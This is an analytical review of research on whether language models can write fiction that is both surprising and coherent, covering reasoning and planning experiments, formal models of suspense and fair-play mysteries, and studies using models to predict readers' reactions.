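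If reasoning improves fiction by making stories more coherent, I'd expect it to improve the plot. Compared with chapters written without a plan, chapters written from trained plans did much better on creativity and language but barely better on plot. I wouldn't rely much on this result, because the plot figures are inconsistent. Untrained plans beat no plan 72% of the time, and trained plans beat untrained ones 62% of the time, so trained plans should beat no plan about 81% of the time, but readers preferred them only 53% of the time.

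Readers in early tests almost always preferred the real chapters to any the model wrote, so Gurung and Lapata left the real ones out of the main comparison.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Larger models allow a simpler test, in which the same model, or a close relative, writes with and without reasoning. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, did this for a writing benchmark and a set of competition maths problems, both scored out of 100:

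| Model | Writing, without reasoning | Writing, with | Maths, without | Maths, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.8 | 20.9 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2 | 79.1 | 24.6 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and R1 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 43.9 | 87.5 |

Reasoning at least doubled the maths scores in most cases and raised the writing scores by less than a point. The writing benchmark covers practical writing as well as fiction, but a second writing benchmark showed the same pattern.

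Bhaskar and colleagues trained six pairs of small models. The two models in each pair differed only in whether they learned to reason before answering. On a creative-writing benchmark, reasoning raised the score in five pairs, by 0.7 to 4.8 points out of 100. In the sixth, built on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning lowered the score from 84.2 to 80.9. Reasoning also lowered that model's score when they repeated the training with either of two other reward models.

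The big exception is LongWriter-Zero, in which Wu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter base model to write at length, once with a planning stage and once without. The version with planning reached a rating of about 1,200 on their test, and the other reached 700. On the usual chess-style scale, a 500-point gap means winning about 95% of direct comparisons. But Qwen2.5-72B was both the judge in the test and the basis for the reward model, so the planning version may partly have learned to produce text that Qwen2.5-72B rates highly.

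Model judges produced all of these scores, and one experiment gives a strong reason to distrust them here. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories in a blind test. Each pair set a reasoning model against a model without reasoning from the same company, on the same premise:

| Comparison | Readers choosing the reasoning model | 95% interval | Pairs in which the model judge chose it |
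|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 vs DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27–58% | 95% |
| GPT-5 vs GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43–78% | 100% |
| GPT-5, longer reasoning, vs GPT-4o | 62.9% | 46–81% | 100% |

None of the readers' preferences was statistically significant. The DeepSeek pair is the better test of reasoning, because R1 and V3 come from the same base model, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o probably differ in many other ways. Readers found R1's stories more emotionally provoking than V3's but leaned towards V3's as more engaging, which is closer to what "compelling" means.

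The judge chose the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs, although the researchers had picked the judge's settings to match human ratings of older stories. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. Sentence length can't be the whole explanation, since R1 and V3 wrote sentences of similar length. If other judges share this bias, even the small gains on the writing benchmarks may be overstated.

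Readers chose the same story only slightly more often than chance would predict. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it makes a large one unlikely for R1, since even the top of the interval puts R1's win rate at only 58%.

Another problem is that a model tested "without reasoning" may still reason. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models to answer without showing any working, but the models answered at length a third of the time. A model writing fiction has even more room to reason, because it can work out what happens next in the story itself. This kind of test is also becoming impossible on the strongest models, because users can no longer switch reasoning off in the leading companies' flagship models.

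### What the models do with their reasoning

Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the steps in the models' reasoning. On maths problems, the models checked their answers and went back when something was wrong, but on writing tasks they mostly divided the work into parts and rarely checked or reconsidered anything. This difference could explain the small gains. A model might decide that Ruth's husband is alive, outline five scenes and start writing without checking whether anybody saw his body.

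Liu and colleagues then taught Qwen3-8B to revise. One model wrote a draft, another criticised it, and the first rewrote the criticism as its own thoughts and revised the draft. They kept only revisions that raised the score, trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for finding and fixing real problems. Its writing score rose from 71.8 to 83.8, compared with 78.4 for reinforcement learning without the revision examples. Models again judged the writing, and the method targets faults such as repetition and ignoring the request, so it may make stories cleaner without making them more gripping.

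The type of reasoning matters in other experiments too. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), models filled gaps in stories. Step-by-step thinking led to the highest share of high-quality passages, 64%, though the average gain was small. Counterfactual thinking did clearly worse, at 55%, even though it resembles how a novelist chooses between possible twists. Reasoning doesn't reliably help models analyse stories either. In *LitVISTA* (2026), a test of narrative structure, it helped GPT-5.1 considerably but tended to make Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worse or less stable.

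### From a rhyme to a plot

Models can also plan without writing anything down, as in the rhyming experiment at Anthropic. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes one couplet in which Claude had to rhyme with "it" and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the internal feature for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. When they suppressed the feature for the rhyme, it ended in "jaguar". When they inserted new target words into 25 other poems, the line ended on the inserted word 70% of the time.

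*What's the Plan?* used a simpler method to change planned rhymes in many other models, so the ability isn't limited to Claude. But *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* found that even large models seldom plan far ahead when they complete couplets. It uses a strict standard for planning: the model must represent a later word, and that representation must cause both the word and something earlier that prepares for it, such as writing "an" rather than "a" before "accountant".

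In Ruth's story, meeting this standard would require the model to represent the husband as alive while it describes the funeral, and to choose a closed coffin for that reason. None of these experiments tests anything like that. Planning a rhyme means choosing one word, a few words ahead, from a short list that fits the sound set by the first line. The writer of a twist has to plan an event that may be 50,000 words away, and decide what would make it good and what to hide until then.

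A reasoning model can write down such a plan and refer back to it, though. The quality of its plots then depends on whether its plans are good and whether it follows them.

### Planning what to withhold

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, tested this with a pipeline that plans a story before writing any prose:

1. A model reads a professional short story, or recalls a famous one such as Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery", and extracts seven beats. For each beat it notes what happens, which technique the author used and what made it memorable.
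2. It adapts the beats to a new story idea. The resulting plan covers what each beat reveals or withholds, where the tension comes from and how the stakes rise.
3. It writes the story from the plan.

One prompt was for a story about a famous actor who hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop. In the version Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote with ordinary prompting, the owner invites the actor to the back room for tea, he confides in her about his father, and they plainly warm to each other. In the pipeline's version, the two part without acknowledging any attraction. The owner then notices a mistake in her ledger and pauses over it before fixing it.

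Sui and colleagues measured tension by how often another model guessed the ending wrong. In the last fifth of the story, the results were:

| | Wrong guesses, ordinary prompt | Wrong guesses, pipeline | Share of the gap to the *New Yorker* closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14% | 34% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19% | 30% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 44% | 41% |

The figure for *New Yorker* stories was 61%. The researchers say the pipeline closes about half the gap, a description that fits Sonnet best. No model's score on a standard creative-writing benchmark changed significantly.

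Since the pipeline begins with a professional story, the improvement might have come from Jackson's sense of structure rather than the model's. Sui and colleagues checked this by removing the first step, so Sonnet planned from the story idea alone. Late guesses were wrong 40% of the time, compared with 34% for the full pipeline, a difference that could easily be chance. So Sonnet didn't need to borrow a particular story's structure. It had presumably learned about structure from the many stories in its training data, as human writers do from reading.

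The researchers had also switched reasoning off throughout, so the improvement came from making the model write a detailed plan. This supports the view that models have some abilities they don't use by default. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) suggests this may be because assistants learn to answer questions and clear up uncertainty, while a novelist often has to leave questions open. On a test of whether a first chapter leaves its mystery unresolved, two leading models scored below 8%, and a model trained for fiction scored 32%.

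The pipeline's benefit to readers is less clear. Five humanities scholars rated the tension in six model-written stories, and both the highest-rated and lowest-rated stories came from the pipeline. Three of the scholars also judged whether a sample of the guessed endings matched what happened. By the model judge's verdicts, the pipeline's stories were slightly harder to predict than the ordinary ones, with 69% of guesses wrong against 67%. When the researchers substituted the scholars' verdicts, the pipeline's stories were easier to predict, with 58% wrong against 67%. The researchers warn against reading much into a sample of six stories, but they report no other check of the pipeline's advantage against human judgement.

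## Why surprise and coherence pull against each other

The experiment with planned stories measured tension by how often a model guessed the ending wrong. A writer could get a perfect score by ending each story with a random disaster, but few people would like those endings, because nothing earlier in the story would have led to them. A good twist needs earlier hints, but those hints also help readers predict it. Economists and computer scientists have tried to describe this conflict mathematically.

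### Surprise as a change of belief

Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, treated a mystery novel as a series of chapters that change what a reader believes. On their definitions, a reader feels suspense when the next chapter may change their beliefs a lot, and surprise when the last chapter has just done so. If μₜ is the probability that the reader gives to an outcome after chapter *t*, the simplest versions are

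surprise = √ Σ (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)²

suspense = √ E[Σ (μₜ₊₁ − μₜ)²]

The sums run over the possible outcomes, and E is the average over everything the next chapter might reveal.

Suppose the reader of Ruth's story gives her husband a 20% chance of being alive, and in the next chapter Ruth has the coffin opened. If it is empty, the reader's belief that he is alive rises by 0.8 and the belief that he is dead falls by 0.8, so the surprise is √(0.64 + 0.64), or 1.13. If his body is inside, both beliefs change by only 0.2 and the surprise is 0.28. Just before the coffin is opened, the suspense is √(0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 0.08), or 0.57. It would be 0.71 if the reader had thought the two outcomes equally likely. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports an experiment with a game based on blackjack that supported this definition of suspense.

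Ely and colleagues assume that readers are rational, which limits how much an author can surprise them. A rational reader's belief today must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold tomorrow. In the example, that average is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 0%, the 20% the reader started with. So if the book settles the question, the squared changes in this belief over the whole book must add up to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on average. The author can spread the changes over many chapters or save them for one scene, but can't increase that average total.

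Ely and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary novelist, Mrs. X, whose books all begin with a dead body in a country house. Late in one book, the reader is 90% sure that the butler did it. Mrs. X would like to reveal that it was the maid. But if she does this in every book, her readers will learn to ignore the clues, and their beliefs won't move until the last page. To keep the clues meaningful, she has to let the butler be guilty in nine such books out of ten. The same problem arises on a much larger scale when a language model gives thousands of users the same kind of twist.

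This definition of surprise has a weakness, because it doesn't require the reader to have expected anything in particular. Bunescu and Uduehi (2022), in *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language*, repeat an example by the mathematician Warren Weaver. Any hand of 13 cards in bridge is one of more than 635 billion equally likely hands, yet most hands surprise nobody. Weaver concluded that an event is surprising when it was much less likely than the alternatives. If a reader suspects 12 guests equally, naming one of them scores 0.96 on Ely and colleagues' measure, which is more than settling an even question between two suspects. But the reader had no expectation for the author to overturn. (When Bunescu and Uduehi tested measures based on Weaver's idea on funny headlines and metaphors, ordinary surprisal identified the creative wording at least as well, and a combination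 worked best.)

### The gullible reader and the brilliant one

A better measure would distinguish a reader who doesn't know from one who has the wrong idea. Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, provide one. Their paper is a revised version of *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories*. "Fair play" is the detective writers' rule that readers should have a real chance of solving the mystery, but not an easy one. The theory uses three imaginary readers:

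- The gullible reader takes the obvious clues at face value, like Dr Watson.
- The brilliant reader draws the best possible conclusions from the clues, like Sherlock Holmes.
- The know-it-all reader knows how the stories are generated, including the writer's habits, but not which ending the writer will choose.

Suppose a story has four suspects and, for simplicity, that the know-it-all reader is already certain who did it. We can then measure any other reader's distance from the truth as the negative natural logarithm of the probability they give the culprit. A reader who knows nothing gives each suspect 25%, so their distance is log 4, or about 1.39. A gullible reader who has fallen for a false trail and gives the culprit only 5% is at a distance of 3.00, so the story has left them further from the truth than if they knew nothing. Wagner and colleagues call this strong surprise. A brilliant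 reader who gives the culprit 70% is at a distance of 0.36.

| Quantity | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong surprise, *δ* | How much further from the truth the gullible reader is than someone who knows nothing | 3.00 − 1.39 = 1.61 |
| Clue effectiveness, Δ(coh) | How much the clues help the brilliant reader | 1.39 − 0.36 = 1.03 |
| Intelligence gap, Δ(intel) | The distance between the two readers | 3.00 − 0.36 = 2.64 |

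The theorem is

*δ* + Δ(coh) ≤ Δ(intel)

In the example, both sides equal 2.64. If the brilliant reader is the only reader, the intelligence gap is zero. Clues that are at all useful then rule out strong surprise, because one reader cannot both draw the right conclusions from the clues and be misled by them.

Stated this way, the theorem is close to simple addition, since the distance from the gullible reader to the brilliant one equals the distance from the gullible reader to ignorance plus the distance from ignorance to the brilliant reader. The more substantial claim is that good mysteries satisfy clue sufficiency, which means that the brilliant reader learns about as much from the clues alone as the know-it-all reader does from everything. Without this condition, the clues could mislead even a perfect reasoner. A writer who always told the same story would also violate it, because readers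 could name the culprit from habit.

The theorem is also about averages. A rational reader who is 90% sure the butler did it will get a shock in one book out of ten. Ely and colleagues count that shock as surprise, but Wagner and colleagues don't, because they average a reader's distance from the truth over all the ways the story could continue. So a rational reader can enjoy a twist, though not in most books.

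Ordinary readers enjoy twists more often than that because they change their minds about the clues. Someone may give the culprit a 5% chance of being guilty while reading, then see after the reveal that the clues justified 70%. Wagner and colleagues call this improvement the hindsight gap. It means the same person can be the gullible reader before the reveal and the brilliant one after it.

Their example is Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. Dr Sheppard, who tells the story and helps the detective Hercule Poirot, turns out to be the murderer. He faked an alibi with a dictaphone, and a moved chair is a clue to where he hid it. Readers see the chair but trust the narrator, so they suspect the victim's stepson. A writer can also cheat because, as Tobin points out, hindsight makes almost any ending look inevitable.

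The balance is harder to keep in longer stories. If each new clue helps the brilliant reader a little more, the false trail has to become more misleading at the same rate, or the surprise shrinks. The author can avoid this by revealing almost nothing for many chapters, but then the plot doesn't seem to move.

### Models against Christie and Conan Doyle

Wagner and colleagues had 13 models write detective stories of 25 paragraphs each. For the gullible reader, they had OpenAI's o3-mini name the likeliest culprit after each paragraph, with instructions to treat the events as real and ignore the possibility of tricks. For the know-it-all reader, they had the writing model continue its own story several times from different points and counted how often each suspect turned out to be guilty. The scores were:

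- surprise: the share of paragraphs at which the gullible reader was wrong
- coherence: the share at which the know-it-all reader was right
- fair play: the know-it-all reader's share of right answers minus the gullible reader's

| Writer | Surprise | Coherence | Fair play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
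| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

The first version of the paper tested models from 2024, and the newer models added in the revision aren't consistently better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest, scored less than half as high on fair play as Llama-3.1-70B. But each model's score comes from about ten stories, and the coherence score is seriously flawed because it is high whenever the writing model settles on a culprit early. That may reflect good planning or just habit. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, named the culprit Blackwood in nine of its ten stories.

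The models also had little chance to plan. They wrote one paragraph at a time without revising, and the reasoning models couldn't see the notes they had made for earlier paragraphs. Turning on reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's fair-play score only from 0.38 to 0.45. These results are a poor guide to what a current model could do with a written plan and several drafts.

Human readers give a clearer picture. Twenty people read 54 of the models' stories, five of Christie's Poirot stories and six of Conan Doyle's Holmes stories between them. They guessed the culprit after each paragraph, and then rated the story from 1 to 5. The fair-play scores below use their guesses in place of the know-it-all reader's:

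| Stories | Fair play | Surprise rating | Fairness rating | Coherence rating | Enjoyment rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poirot | 0.33 | 3.70 | 4.03 | 4.51 | 4.11 |
| Holmes | 0.07 | 3.09 | 3.85 | 4.21 | 4.30 |
| All models | 0.13 | 3.44 | 2.77 | 2.99 | 2.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.21 | 3.50 | 3.11 | 3.72 | 3.41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 3.39 | 2.58 | 2.69 | 2.58 |

Readers found the models' endings about as surprising as Christie's and Conan Doyle's, but they found the stories much less coherent and enjoyed them much less.

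However, the fair-play score is a bad measure of a mystery's quality. Llama-3.1-70B scored slightly higher than Christie, but readers disliked its stories. The Holmes stories scored below the models' average, but readers enjoyed them most. Wagner and colleagues say the stories scored low because they are often about how somebody committed a crime, and the culprit may be fairly obvious. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that a mystery can be very enjoyable without fooling readers about who did it.

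Across individual ratings, enjoyment had a correlation of 0.71 with coherence and only 0.06 with surprise. This counts against the first premise, that compelling fiction needs ideas its readers did not expect. But the question about surprise described the top score as "highly unpredictable", so a senseless ending could receive it. Some of the link between coherence and enjoyment is probably also due to Christie and Conan Doyle being better writers.

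In the Holmes story "The Man with the Twisted Lip", the human readers guessed worse than the simulated gullible reader. Wagner and colleagues suggest that the human readers expected a twist and so dismissed the obvious suspect. If so, they had learned to distrust clues, as Mrs. X's readers would.

There is also some evidence that models' stories become less coherent as they become more surprising. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) compares ways of getting Qwen3.5-27B to write stories of about 250 words. Fine-tuning raised the score for surprise from 2.13 to 2.40 but lowered coherence from 3.90 to 3.34 and engagement from 2.65 to 2.49. Another method, SWAG, raised surprise to 2.33 and lowered coherence to 3.59, but hardly changed engagement.

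This trade-off probably holds for a writer of a given skill. A better writer can achieve more of both, as people did in the film-image study that Lappin describes. Among Wagner and colleagues' own model-written stories, the correlation between surprise and coherence was close to zero (−0.10), but it was −0.38 when they measured coherence by the human readers' guesses. However, when the culprit is obvious, both the simulated reader and the human readers guess correctly, which lowers the surprise score and raises the coherence score. This way of scoring therefore almost guarantees some negative correlation.

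### One model, several readers

The theorem limits what a single reader can experience, not what a writer can produce. It therefore doesn't rule out a language model writing a fair mystery, even though the model has only one set of probabilities and so amounts to a single reader. Christie couldn't be fooled by her own plots either. She needed to know what other people would believe at each point, without believing it herself.

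A model can also act as different kinds of reader, because its probabilities depend on the text it is given. Wagner and colleagues used this when they told o3-mini to be a gullible reader. They also used Gemini 3 Flash, one of the writers in the experiment, as an experienced reader who knew that the stories contained tricks.

A writer could use the same method on Ruth's story. A reasoning model first writes in its notes that the husband is alive, then drafts the funeral with a closed coffin. Someone gives the draft to the same model without the notes and asks who is in the kitchen. Suppose the model assigns a 5% probability to the husband, but 70% when asked to explain every odd detail, including the coffin and the brother's debt. The draft then has the gap that the theorem requires, as measured with a single model. This helps only if the model's probabilities resemble the expectations of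 real readers.

The theorem gives some support to premise 3, that coming up with a surprising idea requires a model of what readers expect. A mystery that is both fair and surprising has to affect two kinds of reader differently, and a writer who can predict both reactions has a much better chance of producing one. But the theorem describes the finished story, not how it was written. A language model could get the same effect by copying an old trick, such as a narrator who turns out to be the killer. Copied tricks stop working once readers have learned them, so a model of readers' expectations matters most for twists that are new to readers.

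### Beyond the whodunit

The theorem assumes a hidden fact, a list of possible answers that the reader knows from the start, and a moment that reveals the right one. Part of *Pride and Prejudice* fits this well, since either Wickham or Darcy is lying about their past. Ruth's story fits less well, because many readers would never consider that her husband might be alive, so he wouldn't be on their list. In *The Metamorphosis*, the most surprising event happens in the first sentence, before any clues could appear. Wagner and colleagues tested only whodunits and warn that the results may not apply even to thrillers.

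Bissell, Paulin and Piper (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Narrative Surprise in Large Language Models*, studied surprise without a fixed list of suspects. They took 30 amateur mystery stories from the website Reedsy and cut each one just before its reveal. They compared four endings for each story: the author's own, two by GPT-4o (which was given examples for one of them) and one by a small model, Phi-3-mini. Four students with experience in literary studies rated the endings on six criteria and picked the most surprising ending for each story.

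The students picked the human ending 58 times out of 120, GPT-4o's endings 34 times with examples and 24 times without, and Phi-3-mini's 4 times. Four of the criteria predicted their choices:

| One more point (out of 5) for | Change in the odds of being picked as most surprising |
|---|---|
| Revealing an earlier event that caused the mystery | +42% |
| Making sense in hindsight, with no loose ends or contradictions | +33% |
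| Being good news for the protagonist | −23% |
| Being predictable | −39% |

The endings that students found most surprising tended to be both harder to predict and easier to make sense of afterwards. This agrees with the definition of narrative surprise and with the idea of a hindsight gap. It seems to conflict with Wagner and colleagues' finding that readers' ratings of surprise and coherence were unrelated, but their surprise ratings measured unpredictability. Bissell and colleagues' students had also just rated how well each ending explained the story, which may have affected their choices. Phi-3-mini's endings were so weak that they may account for part of the pattern.

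Two of GPT-4o's endings fail in opposite ways. In one story, a British agent follows a KGB spy who wears a red scarf. After she is murdered, he sees a red scarf in his colleague's car. In the human ending, the colleague is a double agent who killed her for defecting. In GPT-4o's ending, she turns out to be alive and to have known the agent all along, which is unexpected but explains nothing. In another story, a man enters a virtual-reality game show to pay for his son's medical treatment, and a figure in white tries to wake him. In GPT-4o's ending, this is a simple rescue, which is coherent but dull. In the human ending, the figure is the man's son.

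GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failures are weak evidence about current models, but they suggest it would be useful to test whether a model can tell an ending like the double agent's from one like the spy's return. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* leaves this question for future work because answering it would require carefully matched pairs of unexpected and incoherent stories. Bissell and colleagues' endings come close to such pairs, but they are all from mysteries, where readers are already looking for an explanation. Readers of a family drama may not realise that anything needs explaining until they reach the explanation.

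## Can models tell what a reader will find surprising?

A novelist planning a twist has to predict how readers will react, write an effective scene, and judge whether it works. A person or model can have one of these abilities without the others. Many critics can recognise a good twist but could never write one, and a model might estimate a scene's suspense correctly when asked but ignore suspense when it writes. According to Premise 4, language models have no model of the reader, so success at predicting readers' reactions would count against that premise.

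### Predicting what readers feel

The earliest tests used a model's uncertainty as a stand-in for the reader's. In 2020 David Wilmot and Frank Keller measured suspense as a reduction in a model's uncertainty about the story, and Sui and colleagues report that their measurements correlated strongly with human ratings.

In *Can language models predict the next twist in a story?* (January 2024), Underwood, a professor of English and information sciences, gave GPT-3.5 about 900 words of a published novel at a time, along with a recap, and had it predict what would happen next. A program then measured how far each prediction was in meaning from a summary of the next passage. Underwood made the same kind of predictions for 51 passages from two unfamiliar novels. Underwood's errors and the model's had a correlation of 0.41.

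That is weak evidence, since it comes from one reader and two books. One of the novels may have been harder to predict, which would produce a correlation even if the model and the professor made errors at different points within each book. GPT-3.5 also didn't need any information about the professor to produce the correlation, as long as it predicted poorly on the same passages.

Still, the method picked up deliberate cliffhangers in Conan Doyle's *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, whose first magazine instalment ends with a doctor whispering that he has seen the footprints of a gigantic hound. GPT-3.5's predictions for the novel were worse at the ends of instalments than at other chapter breaks. But Underwood chose this example for its clarity and didn't find the pattern in every one of the seven novels tested.

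*Echoes in AI* (2025) scores plot elements by how rarely they come up when a model continues the same story many times. Four people rated how surprising they found 159 passages from nine LLaMA-3 stories, and the score correlated moderately with their average ratings.

At best, these results show that what surprises a model tends to surprise people too. A writer also has to predict how other people will react.

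In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, a paper from November 2026, researchers at Rutgers University and Netflix directly asked GPT-5.4-mini to read stories one segment at a time and rate from 0 to 100 how suspenseful readers would find them. Ten people rated the same segments. On a set of 20 stories, the model's score differed from the readers' average by more than 20 points in 40% of cases. The model agreed with the readers on whether suspense had risen or fallen since the previous segment 66% of the time when it could see the earlier scores, but only 52% when it couldn't.

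GPT-5.4-mini did much better on large differences. The researchers chose pairs of continuations that it had scored more than 20 points apart, where one score was close to the one it gave the human-written continuation. They then asked five people which of the two better matched the human version. The majority agreed with the model in 94 of 114 cases for suspense and in 91 of 126 for jokes in stand-up routines.

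A small model can usually tell a tense scene from a slack one, but it is unreliable about smaller changes. Sui and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Matlin and colleagues, which also found that language models can't reliably quantify suspense. A twist can depend on small differences, such as whether a closed coffin at a funeral makes readers suspicious or merely sad. Larger models may be better at this. Suspense also differs from surprise, though the two are related, because readers feel suspense before anything has happened.

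### A hundred guesses at the ending

Sui and colleagues wanted to judge finished stories without asking a model for its opinion of them. Their measure, 100-Endings, is the one they used to test their planning pipeline. It works like this:

1. Qwen3-32B reads a story up to the end of one sentence and describes how it will end. It does this 100 times, at a high temperature so that the guesses vary.
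2. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each guess with the real continuation and decides whether it is right.
3. The share of wrong guesses is the score at that point.
4. The program repeats this after nearly every sentence, from 10% to 99% of the way through, and averages the scores.

They applied the measure to 261 *New Yorker* stories, two collections that they class as amateur, and 320 stories that ten leading models had each written in a single draft. They also scored stories from all four groups with the rubric of EQ-Bench, a popular benchmark for creative writing. For this, Claude Sonnet 4 rated each story on 22 criteria:

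| Stories | Wrong guesses, whole story | Wrong guesses, last fifth | EQ-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 76.5% | 60.7% | 78.6 |
| Tell Me a Story (writing workshops) | 69.3% | 31.1% | 60.9 |
| StoryStar (public website) | 65.6% | 37.5% | 45.8 |
| Ten leading models | 63.0% | 21.5% | 81.9 |

By the end, the models' stories had become easy to predict and the *New Yorker* stories mostly had not. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a married man walks a guest home, she invites him up to her apartment, and he leaves without anything happening. With 91% of the story told, 45% of the guesses were still wrong. The models also settled questions sooner after raising them. Within ten positions of a local peak in wrong guesses, the rate fell to about half of the peak in *New Yorker* stories and to less than a quarter in the models' stories.

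Length explains much of the difference near the end. The *New Yorker* stories averaged 3,365 words and the models' stories 1,367, and long stories were harder to predict late on. Sui and colleagues checked for this by sorting the stories by length:

| Length in words | Wrong guesses in last fifth, *New Yorker* | Wrong guesses in last fifth, models |
|---|---|---|
| 94–1,070 | 32.8% (6 stories) | 17.7% (151) |
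| 1,070–1,789 | 32.5% (26) | 22.2% (107) |
| 1,789–3,125 | 55.1% (69) | 29.5% (57) |
| 3,125–4,977 | 68.7% (160) | 30.7% (5) |

They correctly point out that the *New Yorker* leads in every row. But if its stories had the same mix of lengths as the models' stories, its overall figure would be about 37% instead of 61%, and the gap would shrink from 39 percentage points to 16. That estimate depends heavily on the six shortest *New Yorker* stories.

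Another problem is that the reader in this experiment is itself a language model. If Qwen and GPT-5.2 both tend to end stories with forgiveness over tea, Qwen will easily predict GPT-5.2's endings, while a person who has read few machine-written stories might not. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that models share such habits. Post-training made one model family's stories more familiar to that family's own assistant, and mostly the same stories became more familiar to an assistant from an unrelated family. Shared habits could make the models' stories look more predictable than people would find them, but they can't explain why the *New Yorker* stories also beat the other human-written stories.

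### How far people agree with the measure

The human check on 100-Endings was the small study in which five humanities scholars rated the tension in six stories. Their average ratings correlated with the measure at 0.66, but with only six stories, the 95% interval runs from −0.50 to 1.00. In one story 87% of the guesses were wrong and in another 45%, yet the scholars rated the two almost the same, at 2.6 and 2.4 out of 5. Models wrote all six stories, so the study didn't test the comparison with the *New Yorker*.

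Three of the scholars also marked 600 of the guessed endings as right or wrong. Sui and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B matched their verdicts 68% of the time, almost as often as two scholars matched each other (70.5%). But the 68% covers only the guesses on which two scholars agreed, presumably the easier ones. Over all the guesses, the model matched an individual scholar 63% of the time. The model had accepted half of the guesses in the sample, so tossing a coin would have matched about 50%.

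Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions. Qwen3-8B was told to accept a guess if it got the general direction right, for example by matching the emotional arc, while the scholars could accept a guess only if the specific event happened. Qwen3-8B did accept many guesses that the scholars rejected. It was also weakest in the last third of the stories, where the scholars agreed with each other most. This weakness matters because the *New Yorker* and the models differ most near the end.

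### Why a model judge preferred the machines

The EQ-Bench rubric, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, put the groups in a very different order. Claude's ranking of the human writers looks sensible, with the *New Yorker* 18 points above the workshop stories and 33 above the website's. But it scored the machine-written stories above all the human ones. GPT-5.2's stories scored 83.8, about five points above the *New Yorker*.

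Sui and colleagues blame the rubric, because none of its 22 criteria directly covers tension, but eight come close, including how engaging a story is and whether it is unsurprising. On those eight, GPT-5.2 still led by 83.9 to 78.4, even among stories of similar length, so adding a question about tension would probably not fix the ranking. The researchers also offer a more convincing explanation, that model judges reward the surface signs of drama, such as urgent language and named emotions, without checking whether the story holds anything back.

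They reject the rubric's ranking because they find it implausible that a single draft could beat fiction that professionals revised for months and editors selected. That's reasonable, but it means they test both measures by whether *New Yorker* stories rank first. A measure of anything that professional stories have more of, including length, would pass that test.

A model judge may also agree with some readers but not others. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compared five-sentence stories by 60 people and 60 models. The models' stories scored below the average person's on automatic measures of novelty and surprise, and experts' ratings broadly agreed. Non-expert readers and model judges found the models' stories more creative than the people's. A model that predicts ordinary readers' reactions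 well might therefore predict critics' reactions badly, and the sceptic hasn't specified which group a story has to surprise.

### Surprise word by word

Sui's comparison of human and model sentences also uses models as readers. Judged by the models' own probabilities, the human sentences were typically two to four times as surprising as the models' sentences, and this ratio usually rose after post-training. Reasoning models also had higher ratios than their base models. On *New Yorker* stories, for example, the ratio was 2.2 for the base version of OLMo-3-7B, 2.7 for the reasoning version and 3.3 for the ordinary assistant. For Qwen3-4B, it was 3.3 for both the reasoning version and the ordinary assistant, so training a model to reason doesn't clearly raise the ratio more than other post-training does.

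A high ratio doesn't have to mean that the model writes predictably. Suppose again that human writers put Ruth's sister in the kitchen 60% of the time, the neighbour 30% and the husband 10%. Suppose that a model has the opposite taste, and picks the husband 60% of the time, the neighbour 30% and the sister 10%. The two are equally unpredictable, at 1.3 bits each. But by the model's probabilities, the human continuations average

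0.6 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 2.6 bits

This is twice the 1.3 bits for its own continuations. People would also find the model's choices twice as surprising as their own. So a ratio of two can arise just because a model predicts human writers badly, and the base models' ratios were only slightly higher, at 2.1 to 2.3.

One of Sui's controls for this problem was to have a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, do the scoring, which removed most of the gap. The other control was a measure of how much the earlier story helps to predict a sentence. For each word, it is

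log P(word | story and sentence so far) − log P(word | sentence so far)

averaged over the sentence. A rare word is improbable whether or not the model has read the story, so its rarity largely cancels out. By Llama's probabilities, knowing the story typically made the *New Yorker* authors' words 3.7 times as probable and the models' words 5.6 to 6.9 times as probable. The models relied more on what was already on the page.

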